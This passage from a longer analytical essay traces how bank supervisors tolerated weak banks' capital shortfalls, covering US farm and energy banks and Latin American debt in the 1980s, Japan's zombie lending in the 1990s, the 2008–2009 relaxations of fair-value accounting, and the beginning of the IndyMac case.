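Farmers had borrowed heavily against the rising value of their land in the 1970s. Land prices then fell, and Iowa farmland lost 49% of its value in about four years. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* counts 62 farm bank failures in 1985, more than half of all US bank failures that year.

Farm bankers wanted a law that would let them defer their losses. As support for leniency grew in Congress, the federal bank supervisors set up their own programme in 1986, partly to keep Congress from forcing a looser one on them. The programme temporarily exempted a bank from the normal capital requirement if at least a quarter of its loans were to farmers or energy producers. The bank still needed capital of at least 4%, and its troubles had to come from the economy rather than from bad management, high expenses or excessive dividends. Supervisors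 later opened the programme to other banks struggling because of economic conditions beyond their control.

Some bankers and members of Congress doubted that the supervisors meant to grant relief. The FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation* records that all three federal supervisors opposed the loss deferral and compared it to "cooking the books". Congress passed it anyway in 1987, for farm banks with no more than $100 million in assets. These banks could spread farm-loan losses over seven years, so a bank that lost $7 million could report a loss of $1 million a year. Each bank had to adopt a plan to restore its capital. It also had to maintain farming's share of its lending, which preserved the concentration that had got it into trouble.

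| | Net worth certificates | Farm and energy programme | Farm loss deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 29 | 301 | 33 |
| Assets ($ billion) | 40 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Survived or merged without aid | 22 | 236 | 29 |
| Failed or needed more aid | 7 | 65 | 4 |

A bank in either farm programme counts as having survived if, one year after leaving the programme, it was still open or had merged without aid. The FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s* (1998) reports that, among banks with less than $100 million in assets, the 59 that failed after entering the 1986 programme lost 21% of their assets, against 22% for 965 failed banks outside it. The FDIC infers that the extra time did not make the banks much worse.

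The supervisors were also lucky with their timing. Problem loans at farm banks peaked at 6.7% of all loans in mid-1986, the year the programme began, and fell to 2.6% by the end of 1990.

### The loans that the largest banks did not write down

In the 1970s, with the US government's encouragement, the largest American banks took deposits from oil exporters and lent the money to Latin America. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer service its debt of $80 billion, and other countries soon followed. According to Sims and Romero's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, the nine largest American banks had by then lent developing countries nearly 2.9 times their capital.

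The table shows how different losses would have affected a bank with capital of 100 and loans to developing countries of 290.

| Share of the loans written off | Loss | Capital left |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (reserves at the end of 1986) | 38 | 62 |
| 33% (debt that lenders eventually forgave) | 97 | 3 |
| 50% (reserves at the end of 1989) | 145 | −45 |

Supervisors did not make the banks set aside large reserves at once, so reserves still covered only about 13% of the loans four years later. An analysis cited by the FDIC found that Bank of America, Manufacturers Hanover and perhaps Citicorp would have been insolvent if they had valued the loans at market prices. William Seidman, who chaired the FDIC from 1985, later wrote that supervisors had faced a choice between leniency and a panic, and had apparently chosen correctly.

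In the meantime, the International Monetary Fund and other official bodies lent the debtor countries enough to pay the interest. By 1987 it was clear that the countries would not repay most of the loans. Citibank set aside $3.3 billion that year, more than 30% of what it had lent them, and other large banks followed. By the end of 1989 reserves covered nearly half the loans. Under a plan named after Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady, private lenders forgave $61 billion between 1989 and 1994, about a third of the debt. The banks' shareholders bore the losses, and no large bank failed because of these losses.

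While supervisors were lenient about these losses, they were getting stricter about capital. Congress responded to the debt crisis in 1983 by ordering them to set capital rules for banks, and according to the FDIC, they tightened those rules during the decade. Large banks' capital rose relative to their assets. S&Ls, meanwhile, got easier accounting rules and a lower capital requirement.

A count of failed American banks leaves out Latin America, where the leniency may have done much more harm. Sims and Romero write that the rescue loans averted an immediate crisis but let the problem fester. Governments cut spending on infrastructure, health and education, and income per person fell steeply. Bad economic policies and the sudden end of foreign lending also contributed, so it's hard to say how much of this came from the delay in writing down the debt.

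Earlier leniency had also helped create the problem. National banks could lend only a limited share of their capital to any one borrower. In 1979 their supervisor, the Comptroller of the Currency, decided that various public bodies in the same country could count as separate borrowers. Between the end of 1978 and the end of 1982, the eight largest banks increased their loans to developing countries from $36 billion to $55 billion.

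### Why waiting cost less than it did at the S&Ls

The FDIC says its programmes worked because they dealt with temporary problems at a small number of closely watched banks and, above all, because supervisors tried to restrain risk-taking. The agency was judging its own work, although it had doubts about the net worth certificates and opposed the 1987 deferral.

A temporary shock can't be the whole explanation, because S&Ls suffered the same one. At the end of 1982, 222 S&Ls were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules, which counted goodwill as an asset. Short-term interest rates then fell by nearly five percentage points, but by September 1986 only 29% of the 222 were solvent again, while 36% were still insolvent and the rest had ceased to exist. The banks that lent to developing countries survived even though those loans never recovered their full value.

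The savings banks may have been stronger than those S&Ls. Some had low capital but were still solvent on their books, and the programme excluded banks that had caused their own losses. A programme that admits only the stronger applicants will have a high survival rate even if it doesn't help them.

As a partial check on this, the FDIC asked which survivors would have faced closure under a 1991 rule that generally requires supervisors to close a bank whose capital stays at or below 2% of assets. The rule might have closed 12 of the 22 surviving savings banks but only 50 of the 236 surviving farm and energy banks. Waiting therefore probably saved some very weak savings banks. Most of the surviving farm and energy banks never became that weak, and many might have survived without special treatment.

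Selection also affects how to interpret the similar losses at failed banks inside and outside the farm and energy programme. If supervisors admitted stronger banks, those that failed should have cost less than other failures. The similar losses could mean that waiting did some damage, or that supervisors were not very good at picking survivors, as some researchers have concluded.

Supervisors did have useful information about which farm banks were likely to fail. The *History of the Eighties* reports that, of the fifth of farm banks that had lent out the largest share of their assets in 1982, 10.3% failed in 1986 or 1987, compared with 1.6% of the rest. Most failed farm banks were in counties where other farm banks stayed profitable, so "economic conditions beyond their control" can at most partly explain the failures.

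Edward Kane objects to judging the programmes by whether banks survived. He argues that the FDIC was in effect giving weak banks capital without asking for dividends, so the programmes succeeded only if society earned enough on that capital to justify the gift. The FDIC's figures don't show whether it did, because they leave out any charge for the risk the FDIC took.

Supervising 29 savings banks closely was easier than supervising hundreds of insolvent S&Ls. The farm and energy banks were more numerous but had only $43 million in assets on average, so even a bad mistake would have cost little. Size can't explain the outcome at the lenders to developing countries, which were among the largest banks in the United States. Their higher capital requirements and the years they had to absorb the losses are more plausible reasons.

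Limits on growth are the best-supported explanation for why forbearance cost little at the savings banks. Suppose that officials in 1982 thought interest rates were equally likely to fall or stay high, that acting at once would have cost $4.8 billion, and that waiting would have cost $0.4 billion if rates fell. Waiting was then cheaper on average as long as it would cost less than about $9 billion if rates stayed high. A savings bank that couldn't expand was unlikely to double its losses, but Empire Savings, the Texas S&L that grew more than twentyfold in two years, could multiply its losses many times over.

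The lack of shareholders also helped. When rates fell, the gains stayed in the savings banks and rebuilt their capital, and no owners stood to profit from a reckless bet. Many savings banks later lost this protection when they converted to shareholder ownership, and a number of those in New England invested in the region's property boom and failed in the early 1990s.

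## Japan, 1990 to 2003

Japanese share prices fell by about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Banks had secured many of their loans with land, so they now faced large losses when borrowers failed. Under its "convoy" system, the Ministry of Finance had long regulated banks so that even the weakest could keep going. No major bank had failed since the Second World War.

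*The financial crisis in Japan during the 1990s* (Nakaso, 2001) is an account by someone who worked on the central bank's response from 1993 to 2000. Officials expected the economy and land prices to recover, so they waited, much as American officials had waited for interest rates to fall.

In December 1994 two Tokyo credit cooperatives failed. The law limited what the deposit insurer could spend on any one failure, so the authorities asked almost every financial institution in the country to contribute. Relying on such contributions became impractical in August 1995, when Kizu Credit Cooperative failed with expected losses of more than ¥1 trillion (about $10 billion).

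### The housing lenders and the failures of 1997

The jusen were seven housing lenders that banks and other financial institutions had founded in the 1970s. In the 1980s they moved into lending to property developers, a business they knew little about. Their troubles made headlines in 1993. Two years later, ministry inspectors put the losses at ¥6.4 trillion, and the government had still not settled who would bear them. Under the eventual plan, the founding banks took ¥3.5 trillion, other banks that had lent to the jusen took ¥1.7 trillion, agricultural lenders took ¥0.5 trillion and taxpayers paid the remaining ¥0.7 trillion.

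The 1996 bailout of the jusen caused public outrage. Nakaso suggests this may have been partly because the jusen took no deposits and had little to do with most people's lives. For more than a year afterwards, it was almost taboo for politicians to propose spending public money on banks. The government later made ¥60 trillion available, nearly 90 times what it had spent on the jusen.

By early 1997 some of the largest banks were in trouble. The ministry persuaded insurers and two other banks to put new capital into Nippon Credit Bank, and the central bank contributed too. Nippon Credit failed 17 months later. According to *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008), the ministry was still insisting in 1997 that the banks would need no public money.

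Four financial firms failed that November. The first, a medium-sized securities firm called Sanyo, defaulted on only ¥8.3 billion of short-term loans from other institutions. But nobody had defaulted in that market before, and banks became afraid to lend to one another. By December the Bank of Japan was supplying ¥22 trillion to keep the market working. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank failed on 17 November. Yamaichi, one of the four largest securities firms, failed a week later after revealing more than ¥200 billion in hidden debts. When a regional bank failed on 26 November, depositors queued to withdraw their money from other banks. The panic that officials had feared happened despite their years of leniency.

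The panic ended the taboo on using public money to rescue banks. In February 1998 parliament provided ¥30 trillion, including ¥13 trillion to recapitalise banks. No bank wanted to look weak by applying alone, so all the major banks applied together. They received only ¥1.8 trillion, which investors thought far too little. In June a new Financial Supervisory Agency took over bank supervision from the Ministry of Finance. A law passed that autumn let the government nationalise failing banks, and the government took over Long-Term Credit Bank in October and Nippon Credit Bank in December.

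The government injected more capital in March 1999. According to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2003), no leaders of the top banks had to resign when the banks received public money in the late 1990s. In the model of Martynova and colleagues, a backstop makes banks raise their own capital because the owners fear losing control, but Japanese managers who expected to keep their jobs had less to fear.

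### How weak banks reported enough capital

Internationally active Japanese banks needed capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, and domestic banks needed 4%. A bank had to report a loan as non-performing if the borrower had missed interest payments for more than three months or had gone bankrupt, or if the bank had eased the loan's terms. It could postpone the missed payments and the bankruptcy by lending the borrower enough to pay the interest. This was cheap when interest rates were low. A bank could keep a loan of 100 at 2% interest current by lending the borrower 2 a year.

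Even when a bank admitted that a borrower was in difficulty, it could preserve capital by restructuring the loan and giving it a milder label. Caballero and colleagues explain that a bank usually had to set aside 70% of a loan it classed as "at risk", but at most 15% of one it restructured and classed as needing "special attention". Peek and Rosengren (2003), in *Unnatural Selection*, cite a newspaper's finding that banks had classed nearly 75% of their loans to firms that went bankrupt in 2000 as sound or merely in need of monitoring.

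The new supervisor sometimes opposed stricter lending. After foreign investors bought Long Term Credit Bank in 2000 and renamed it Shinsei, the bank began to refuse credit to weak borrowers. Peek and Rosengren quote the supervisor's commissioner as saying that "Shinsei should behave in line with other Japanese banks."

From early 1998, banks could also choose how to value their shares and land. A bank whose shares had fallen could keep them on its books at the price it had paid, and raise the value of land it had bought decades earlier to the current price. American S&Ls had done much the same in 1982, when they revalued their offices but not their mortgages.

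Expected tax savings made an even bigger difference. When a bank sets money aside for a bad loan, the tax authority may not let it deduct the loss until later, for instance when the borrower goes bankrupt. The deduction then reduces the bank's tax bill if the bank has taxable profits. Accountants call this expected saving a deferred tax asset, and Japanese banks could count it as capital.

Suppose a bank has loans worth 1,000 after setting aside money for losses, and debts of 990, so its capital is 10. It has 100 of losses that it hasn't yet deducted from its taxable income, expects profits of 20 a year and pays tax at 40%. Its reported capital depends on how many years of future profits its auditor accepts.

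| Years of profits accepted | Expected profits | Tax credit | Reported capital | Capital as % of loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 24 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

The bank meets the 4% minimum with five years of profits but fails with three. The credit is also a poor cushion against losses. A bank that loses more than it expected will probably make lower profits too, so the credit loses value just when the bank needs capital, and it is worth nothing if the bank closes.

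*The rise of deferred tax assets in Japan* (Skinner, 2008) found that the major banks recorded ¥6.6 trillion of these assets when they adopted deferred tax accounting in the 1998 financial year, and would have been insolvent without them. The assets still made up about half of core capital at most major banks in September 2002, according to *Japan's Resona asks for government bailout* (Risk.net). Many countries allow companies to record deferred tax assets, but Japan's supervisors were lenient in letting banks with long records of losses count so much of their hoped-for profit as capital.

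### Who received the new loans

In the published version of *Unnatural Selection*, Peek and Rosengren (2005) tested whether banks were lending to weak firms to avoid reporting losses. Japanese records show how much each listed company owes each of its lenders, so they could see whether a particular bank had increased its loans to a particular firm in each year from 1993 to 1999. They compared this with the firm's financial health and with how far the bank's reported capital ratio was above its required minimum. They also controlled for industry, year, and the firm's size and access to the bond market.

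Firms with poor finances were more likely to get additional credit, especially at banks near their capital minimum. The 2003 version covers about 97,000 observations, each of a bank and one of its borrowers in a single year. At banks more than two percentage points above their minimum, a firm whose return on assets and share of liquid assets were both one standard deviation below average had roughly 40% higher odds of a loan increase than an average firm. At banks within one percentage point of their minimum, the weaker firm's odds were roughly 60% higher.

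Peek and Rosengren's other results make it less likely that weak firms got more credit simply because they asked for it, or because banks knew they were about to recover. Insurers and other non-bank lenders with no corporate ties to a firm were not significantly more likely to lend to it when it was weak. And between 1996 and 1998, the share prices of firms whose total loans had grown did about 2.4% worse over the following year than those of other firms. The gap was over 3% when the main bank, which was supposed to know the firm best, had lent more.

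Banks also had reasons other than capital rules to favour weak firms. Main banks did so more than other banks, perhaps because of a traditional duty to stand by their customers. Government-controlled banks did so too, more likely because of political pressure than to protect their reported capital.

Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016), in *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005)*, reanalysed the published data because the original method did not correctly measure how a bank's capital changed its response to weak borrowers. They confirmed that poorly capitalised banks favoured weak firms more strongly, but found that better-capitalised banks favoured them too. They conclude that a wish to improve reported capital can't explain why the better-capitalised banks did so. The objection is fair, but it relies on reported capital ratios. The governor of the Bank of Japan told parliament that banks'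 average ratio in March 2001 would have been 7% instead of 11% under American standards, so some of the apparently strong banks were probably weak.

### Zombie firms and their healthy competitors

Kane had used "zombie" for insolvent American lenders that stayed open. In Japan the word came to mean borrowers who could not repay. Zombie lending means giving such borrowers new or cheaper credit so that the lender does not have to record a loss.

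Caballero and colleagues classed a firm as a zombie if it paid less interest than the safest borrowers would. For each firm and year they calculated a minimum interest bill, using the prime rate for bank loans and the lowest rate on recent convertible bonds for bond debt. For example, a firm that owes 100 in short-term loans at a minimum rate of 2%, 100 in long-term loans at 3% and 50 in bonds at 1% has a minimum bill of 5.5. If it pays only 4, somebody is probably subsidising it, and it counts as a zombie for that year. The test ignores profits because a definition that included low profits would have automatically made industries with many zombies look unhealthy.

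Until 1993, between 5% and 15% of listed firms were zombies. The share stayed above 25% in every year after 1994 and reached about 30% in the early 2000s. Zombies were smaller than average, so they held only about 15% of all firms' assets. In construction their share of assets rose from 4.5% before 1994 to 20.4% between 1996 and 2002, while in manufacturing, which faced foreign competition, it rose from 3.1% to 9.6%.

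A zombie firm keeps workers and customers who would otherwise move to better firms, so its competitors pay higher wages and charge lower prices. Caballero and colleagues tested for this damage using data on about 2,000 listed firms a year from 1981 to 2002. When zombies' share of an industry's assets rose by 10 percentage points, a healthy firm's yearly investment fell by about 2.3% of its capital, and its job growth fell by about 0.7 percentage points.

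The table gives their estimates of how much the typical healthy firm lost between 1993 and 2002 because zombies' share of its industry had risen above its 1981–1992 average. The cautious estimates, in brackets, count only the effect on healthy firms beyond the effect on zombies in the same industry.

| Industry | Typical yearly investment (% of capital) | Investment lost over ten years (% of capital) | Job growth lost over ten years (percentage points) |
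|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale | 11.8 | 43.2 (17.0) | 12.4 (4.0) |
| Retail | 18.7 | 18.8 (7.4) | 6.0 (2.0) |
| Construction | 13.7 | 29.9 (11.7) | 9.2 (3.0) |
| Property | 9.2 | 28.4 (11.2) | 9.5 (3.1) |
| Services | 22.2 | 30.2 (11.9) | 10.9 (3.6) |

Healthy firms in wholesale trade lost more than three and a half years' worth of investment, or nearly a year and a half's worth by a more cautious estimate. Few of these losses would appear in a count of failed banks or in the deposit insurer's accounts.

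### Weak demand, mislabelled firms and missing laws

A slump in an industry could both create zombies and discourage healthy firms from investing. Caballero and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing healthy firms with zombies in the same industry and year. The effect on investment remained. The effect on jobs was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards once they also controlled for each firm's sales growth.

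Even the investment result doesn't show how much of Japan's slump zombie firms caused. Kawai and Morgan (2013), in *Banking Crises and "Japanization"*, list inadequate monetary and fiscal policy and a loss of industrial competitiveness among the possible causes, along with the delay in restructuring banks. Subsidised credit also kept some people in work during a weak decade. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their model whether that benefit outweighed the lost productivity.

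The interest test also misses zombies that pay a normal rate with money from a new loan, and it can mislabel a healthy firm that repaid its debts partway through the year. Hoshi checked 26 firms with top credit ratings over five years and found only one wrong label, but the test often missed firms on a published list of troubled companies. Under 18 alternative definitions, zombies' share of assets in 2002 ranged from 11% to 28%. Peek and Chakraborty point out in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* that some firms in financial distress were still productive, so lending them more was not always a mistake.

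Nakaso defends the officials by arguing that they lacked the means to act earlier. The deposit insurer had only ¥300 billion in 1987 and could not inject capital into a bank. Until 1998, no law let the government nationalise a large bank. Officials who closed a big bank in 1993 would have had to improvise, with a real risk of a run on the others. The S&L insurer also could not afford to close the firms it insured.

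But the government could have asked parliament for the powers and the money, as Sweden's government did soon after its banking crisis broke out in 1992. That request was hard to make while the government was telling the public that the banks would need no help, and the jusen bailout made it harder. The lack of legal powers and money therefore explains much of what supervisors did in any given year, but much less of why that lack lasted until 1998.

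### Takenaka's programme and the Resona case

Supervision became stricter in stages. The supervisor, by then called the Financial Services Agency, began special inspections under its *Advanced Reform Program* (2001) in October of that year. Inspectors examined large borrowers whose reputation in the markets was changing, while the banks were still preparing their own assessments. They moved 34 of 149 borrowers into the "danger of bankruptcy" class, which raised the required reserves from 15% of the loan to 70%.

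In September 2002 Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi put his economics minister, Heizo Takenaka, in charge of the Financial Services Agency. Takenaka replaced Hakuo Yanagisawa, who had opposed putting more public money into the banks. Official figures put banks' bad loans at about ¥52 trillion, though according to the newspaper Dawn, some analysts thought the true figure was more than three times as high. Takenaka was new to bank supervision, so he could reveal losses without revealing that he had been slow to act on them. Banks and ruling-party lawmakers resisted, and he had to postpone his first report.

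The *Program for Financial Revival* (2002) followed on 30 October and committed the agency to roughly halving the share of bad loans at major banks by the 2004 financial year. In the programme's work schedule, the agency asked accountants to examine whether banks should value loans by discounting the payments they expected to receive. The agency would also publish the gap between the major banks' own assessments and those of its inspectors, so a bank that overvalued its loans risked embarrassment. Yet in the same schedule the agency threatened action against banks that missed their targets for lending to smaller firms, so banks were still under pressure to keep lending.

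The first big test came from an auditor in May 2003, when Resona, the country's fifth-largest banking group, announced that its main bank's capital ratio was about 2%, half the domestic minimum. At the agency commissioner's press conference (2003), reporters asked about news that the auditor had counted tax credits against only three years of future profits instead of five, as in the example above, while an official council was still debating the rule. The commissioner replied that banks and their auditors should basically decide such matters under the existing accounting rules. In The Japan Times' *Ex-Resona chief blames auditors* (2003), Resona's former president argued that with an earlier warning the bank could have cut its lending and avoided a bailout.

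The government injected ¥1.96 trillion into Resona, more than it had given all the major banks together in March 1998 and enough to raise the bank's capital ratio well above 10%. It made the bank write down its existing capital to cover past losses, but treated it as solvent. Within months the bank reported losses almost as large as the injection. The minister later denied at a press conference that Resona had been insolvent all along, arguing that an asset's value depends partly on how managers intend to use it. That is true of some assets, but losses on that scale suggest that the earlier accounts were still too generous.

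Bad loans at the major banks fell from about 8% of lending in March 2002 to about 5% two years later, according to the Japan Economic Foundation, and the banks later met the target. The economy began to recover in 2002, which helped borrowers repay and gave banks profits to set against their losses. The recovery probably does not explain the whole fall, because the economy had also grown between 1993 and 1997 and again in 1999 and 2000, while the share of zombie firms rose and then stayed high. After 2002 banks also collected loans, restructured borrowers and sold bad loans to a state-owned company and other buyers. A bank that sells a loan has to accept what a buyer will pay, so it can no longer keep the loan on its books at a higher value.

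## Accounting rules relaxed in the 2008 crisis

Japanese banks could report bad loans at full value for years partly because nobody quoted prices for those loans. By 2007 many American and European banks held mortgage-backed securities, which entitle their owner to a share of the payments on thousands of home loans. Dealers quoted prices for these securities, and banks used those prices in their accounts under fair-value accounting, which records an asset at what it would sell for today instead of what its owner paid.

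Suppose a bank has debts of 950 and assets of 1,000, including a mortgage security bought for 100. Its capital is 50, or 5% of assets, and its supervisor requires at least 4%. House prices fall, and the quoted price of the security drops from 100 to 60. Under the international rules of the time, the effect on the bank's capital depended on how the bank had classified the security.

| Category | Reported value | Effect on profit | Capital | Capital as % of assets |
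|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 60 | −40 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Available for sale | 60 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Held to maturity, or loan | 100 | 0 | 50 | 5.0 |

A bank that meant to trade the security had to report the loss in its profits at once. A bank that might sell it left the loss out of profits but still deducted it from the capital in its accounts, although many supervisors ignored such losses when they checked whether a bank had enough capital. A bank that planned to wait for the borrowers to repay could leave the value at 100 until something specific went wrong, such as a default. Although the banks in the first and last rows own the same assets, only the one in the last row meets the capital rule.

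Sir David Tweedie chaired the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body whose rules more than 100 countries used. He defended fair value accounting before the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008). Central bankers had told him that fair value could have bankrupted banks during the Latin American debt crisis. Tweedie responded by asking whether those banks would have kept lending if they had been required to show the loans losing value from the start.

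### The European change of October 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and capital ratios at banks in many countries were falling towards their minimums. European banks were about to report their results for the quarter that ended on 30 September. The IASB's rules did not let them move assets out of the trading category.

On 4 October the leaders of France, Britain, Germany and Italy met in Paris. According to IAS Plus' *19-point plan emerges from EU G8 heads of state summit* (2008), they demanded that European banks get the same freedom to reclassify assets as their foreign competitors, including assets they already held. Three days later the EU's finance ministers said in the Ecofin Council's *Immediate responses to financial turmoil* (2008) that they expected a solution by the end of the month. They wanted it to apply from the third quarter, which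 had already ended.

The threat came from the European Commission. It could propose deleting words from an international standard the EU had adopted, though it couldn't add any. The commissioner in charge said publicly that he had the legislation ready. The deletion would have let banks move assets at the price they had paid, without telling investors. Tweedie also feared that the United States would give up on a common global standard if Europe made another exception. He described the episode to the Treasury Committee as "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away" and said he had considered resigning.

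The IASB gave way within days. Its trustees suspended the usual consultation, and the board decided not to hold even a shortened one of eight days. On 13 October it issued *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008). EFRAG, the EU's accounting adviser, also skipped public consultation, according to its *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*. The European Commission adopted the change on 15 October.

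The new text let banks reclassify assets in "rare circumstances", and the IASB gave that quarter's market turmoil as a possible example. Banks could move trading assets, except derivatives, into any other category, and assets available for sale into the loan category. They had to disclose in the notes to their accounts which assets they had moved and how the fair value of those assets had changed since.

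A bank that reclassified a security before November could also backdate the change to any day from 1 July, as Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2017) explain in *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis*. In late October, the bank in the example could see that the price had dropped to 60, backdate the reclassification to 1 July, and report the security at 100. It could choose not to reclassify any security that had gained value.

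European leaders justified their demand by pointing to American rules, which already allowed some reclassification. This was competition in laxity, and Tweedie thought the comparison was selective. He told the Treasury Committee that the Americans had tougher rules for writing down assets after a bank had reclassified them, and that people who wanted the lenient part of a foreign standard did not ask for the strict part. Other witnesses blamed the French government and French banks for the pressure. Two weeks after the amendment, the Commission asked the board to address three more issues, but this time the board insisted on consulting first.

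### Which banks reclassified assets

*Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* (2023), the later version of the study by Bischof and colleagues, covers 302 listed banks in 39 countries. Of these banks, 124 reclassified assets in 2008, and 82 of those raised their core capital by doing so. The table shows the study's estimates of how much each measure added to the core capital of all 302 banks that year.

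| Measure | € billion |
|---|---|
| Government support | 107.8 |
| Lower provisions for bad loans | 35.8 |
| New shares and other market transactions | 29.7 |
| Expected tax savings | 23.7 |
| Reclassified assets | 19.1 |
| Asset sales | 3.6 |

Reclassification contributed about 9% of the total. Together with two other accounting choices, lower provisions and expected tax savings (which Japanese banks had relied on), it made up more than a third of the total without bringing in any new money.

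Banks close to their capital minimum used the option most. Those with an above-average cushion were about 19 percentage points less likely to reclassify than the rest. Weak banks also have other reasons to make their results look better, such as meeting a profit target, so Bischof and colleagues looked at countries where supervisors ignored some or all losses on assets available for sale when calculating capital. There, reclassifying these assets would help profits or appearances but not the capital ratio. Among banks that reclassified anything, those in such countries were 17 to 26 percentage points less likely to move these assets, which is good evidence that banks were responding to the capital rule.

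Hindsight also affected how much banks gained from reclassifying. In 2009, when they had to decide before they knew which way prices would go, only eight gained any capital, for a total of €0.5 billion.

Investors seem to have taken the choice as a bad sign. A bank's shares did about 1% worse than the market on the day it announced gaining capital this way, although the estimate is imprecise. Only 42 of the 124 banks made all the required disclosures. At the others, the gap between the shares' buying and selling prices widened, which usually happens when traders suspect that others know more than they do.

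The banks that gained capital by reclassifying did worse in later years than other banks. In 2011 European supervisors estimated how much capital each bank would have left in a severe downturn. The estimated core capital ratio for 2012 averaged 6.7% for the reclassifying banks and 8.3% for the other banks in the sample. Between September 2008 and July 2012 the reclassifying banks' shares lost roughly half their value, while other banks' shares lost less than a fifth. Weaker banks had chosen to reclassify, so these gaps don't show that reclassifying harmed them. But it clearly didn't restore them to health, and credit ratings fell furthest at those that received no government support.

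### The American change of April 2009

American banks follow the accounting rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), another private body. On 12 March 2009, three days after American share prices reached their lowest point of the crisis, FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, appeared before a congressional subcommittee. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, said he had previously opposed having Congress legislate on specific accounting rules (*Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski*, 2009).

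He now guaranteed that one of several bills on the subject would become law before early April, according to Insurance Journal's *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009). Spencer Bachus, the senior Republican on the full committee, also threatened legislation. FEI (2009), an association of finance executives, reported that another Republican, Randy Neugebauer, told Herz, "Don't make us tell you what to do, just do it".

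Herz testified that standard-setters should not try to dampen the economic effects of honest reporting, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009). A representative of large investors also defended the existing rules. But Herz and an official from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the FASB, promised new guidance within three weeks. The board then published a proposal on 16 March and approved the changes on 2 April, according to the *Mark to Market Timeline of Events*.

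One change, as described in CFO's *Congress Members Fume at Fair Value* (2009), was that companies valuing assets in markets with few trades would rely less on the last sale price and more on judgement, including estimates of the cash the asset would bring in. If the mortgage security had last sold for 60, a bank could argue that the seller had been desperate and estimate its value at, say, 80.

The other change reduced write-downs. Until then, a bank that judged a fall in price to be more than temporary had to charge all of it against profits. Now, if the bank did not intend to sell and would probably not have to, it charged only the part that reflected payments it no longer expected to receive. If expected defaults explained 10 of a fall of 40 and a shortage of buyers explained the other 30, the charge dropped from 40 to 10. American supervisors did not deduct the remaining 30 from a bank's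 capital, so its regulatory capital was 30 higher than under the old rule. By April, the FASB had thus weakened the tougher American write-down rules that Tweedie had mentioned in November. It also let banks apply both changes to the quarter that had ended two days before the vote.

Huizinga and Laeven (2012), in *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*, used share prices to check the asset values that American banks reported. If two banks have similar accounts but the one with more mortgage securities has less valuable shares, investors probably value those securities below their reported value. Huizinga and Laeven found such gaps for property loans and mortgage securities, especially at larger banks. Banks with large holdings of mortgage securities also set aside less money for bad loans, and distressed banks used their freedom in classifying the securities to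 raise reported values.

Investors in a panic can undervalue bank shares just as they can undervalue mortgages, so share prices alone can't prove that the accounts were wrong. The evidence on provisions and classification is harder to explain by panic. *Accounting Discretion of Banks During a Financial Crisis*, an earlier version of the paper, estimates smaller discounts at distressed banks, which Huizinga and Laeven attribute to the government safety net. The test may therefore understate how much the weakest banks overvalued their assets.

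That version also found that shares in banks with large holdings of mortgage securities rose when standard-setters relaxed fair-value accounting. But the owners of a weak bank gain from extra time even when it harms the public, so the rise in share prices is poor evidence that the change was good policy.

### Whether write-downs forced banks to sell

The politicians had a serious argument. After the write-down, the bank in the example has capital of 10, which at 4% can support assets of only 250. Unless it raises about 28 more in capital, it has to sell assets worth about 710. If many banks do this at once, prices fall further, and every other bank that holds the same securities has to write them down too. If the borrowers behind the security will eventually repay enough to make it worth 90, a price of 60 reflects a lack of buyers with cash, and the rule is destroying sound banks. Tweedie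 accepted that accounting and capital rules together could produce this kind of spiral.

Laux and Leuz (2009), in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that fair-value accounting had contributed to the crisis. They acknowledged that fire sales may have occurred in certain markets but found little evidence that fair-value accounting had caused them. They also found little support for the claim that banks had written assets down too far. If anything, the evidence suggested that banks were still overvaluing their assets.

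The make-up of banks' balance sheets helps explain this. In the sample of Bischof and colleagues, trading assets and available-for-sale assets averaged only 11% of a bank's total assets, and many supervisors already ignored losses on available-for-sale assets. But the average may not represent the banks that mattered most. Paul Boyle, who ran Britain's Financial Reporting Council, told the Treasury Committee that traded financial instruments made up more than half of the assets at some banks. Governments also injected capital and relaxed the rules before anyone could see what strict enforcement would have done, so the evidence can't rule out that these measures prevented a spiral.

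Even if the danger was real, it could have been dealt with without relaxing the accounting rules. Tweedie and Boyle both argued that bank supervisors could calculate capital differently from accountants. A supervisor worried about fire sales could have lowered the minimum from 4% to 1% for a year, or left some losses out of the calculation, while the accounts still showed the security at 60. But the supervisor would have had to announce the decision, defend it and say when it would end.

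Changing how banks measure their assets avoids all of this. A bank that had 1% capital yesterday now reports 5%, above the unchanged 4% minimum, without any supervisor deciding to spare it. As with the S&Ls' goodwill, a supervisor who applies the rule to the letter will find that the bank passes. Investors also lose information, because they read the same accounts.

### IndyMac's backdated capital

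A supervisor can also adjust the measure for a single bank. IndyMac was a large Californian savings institution supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the Bank Board's successor. A US rule of 1991, known as prompt corrective action, ties supervisors' actions to a bank's capital ratio. Under this rule, IndyMac counted as "well capitalised" only if its capital was at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. Below that, it needed a waiver from the FDIC to take brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers across the country and place with banks.

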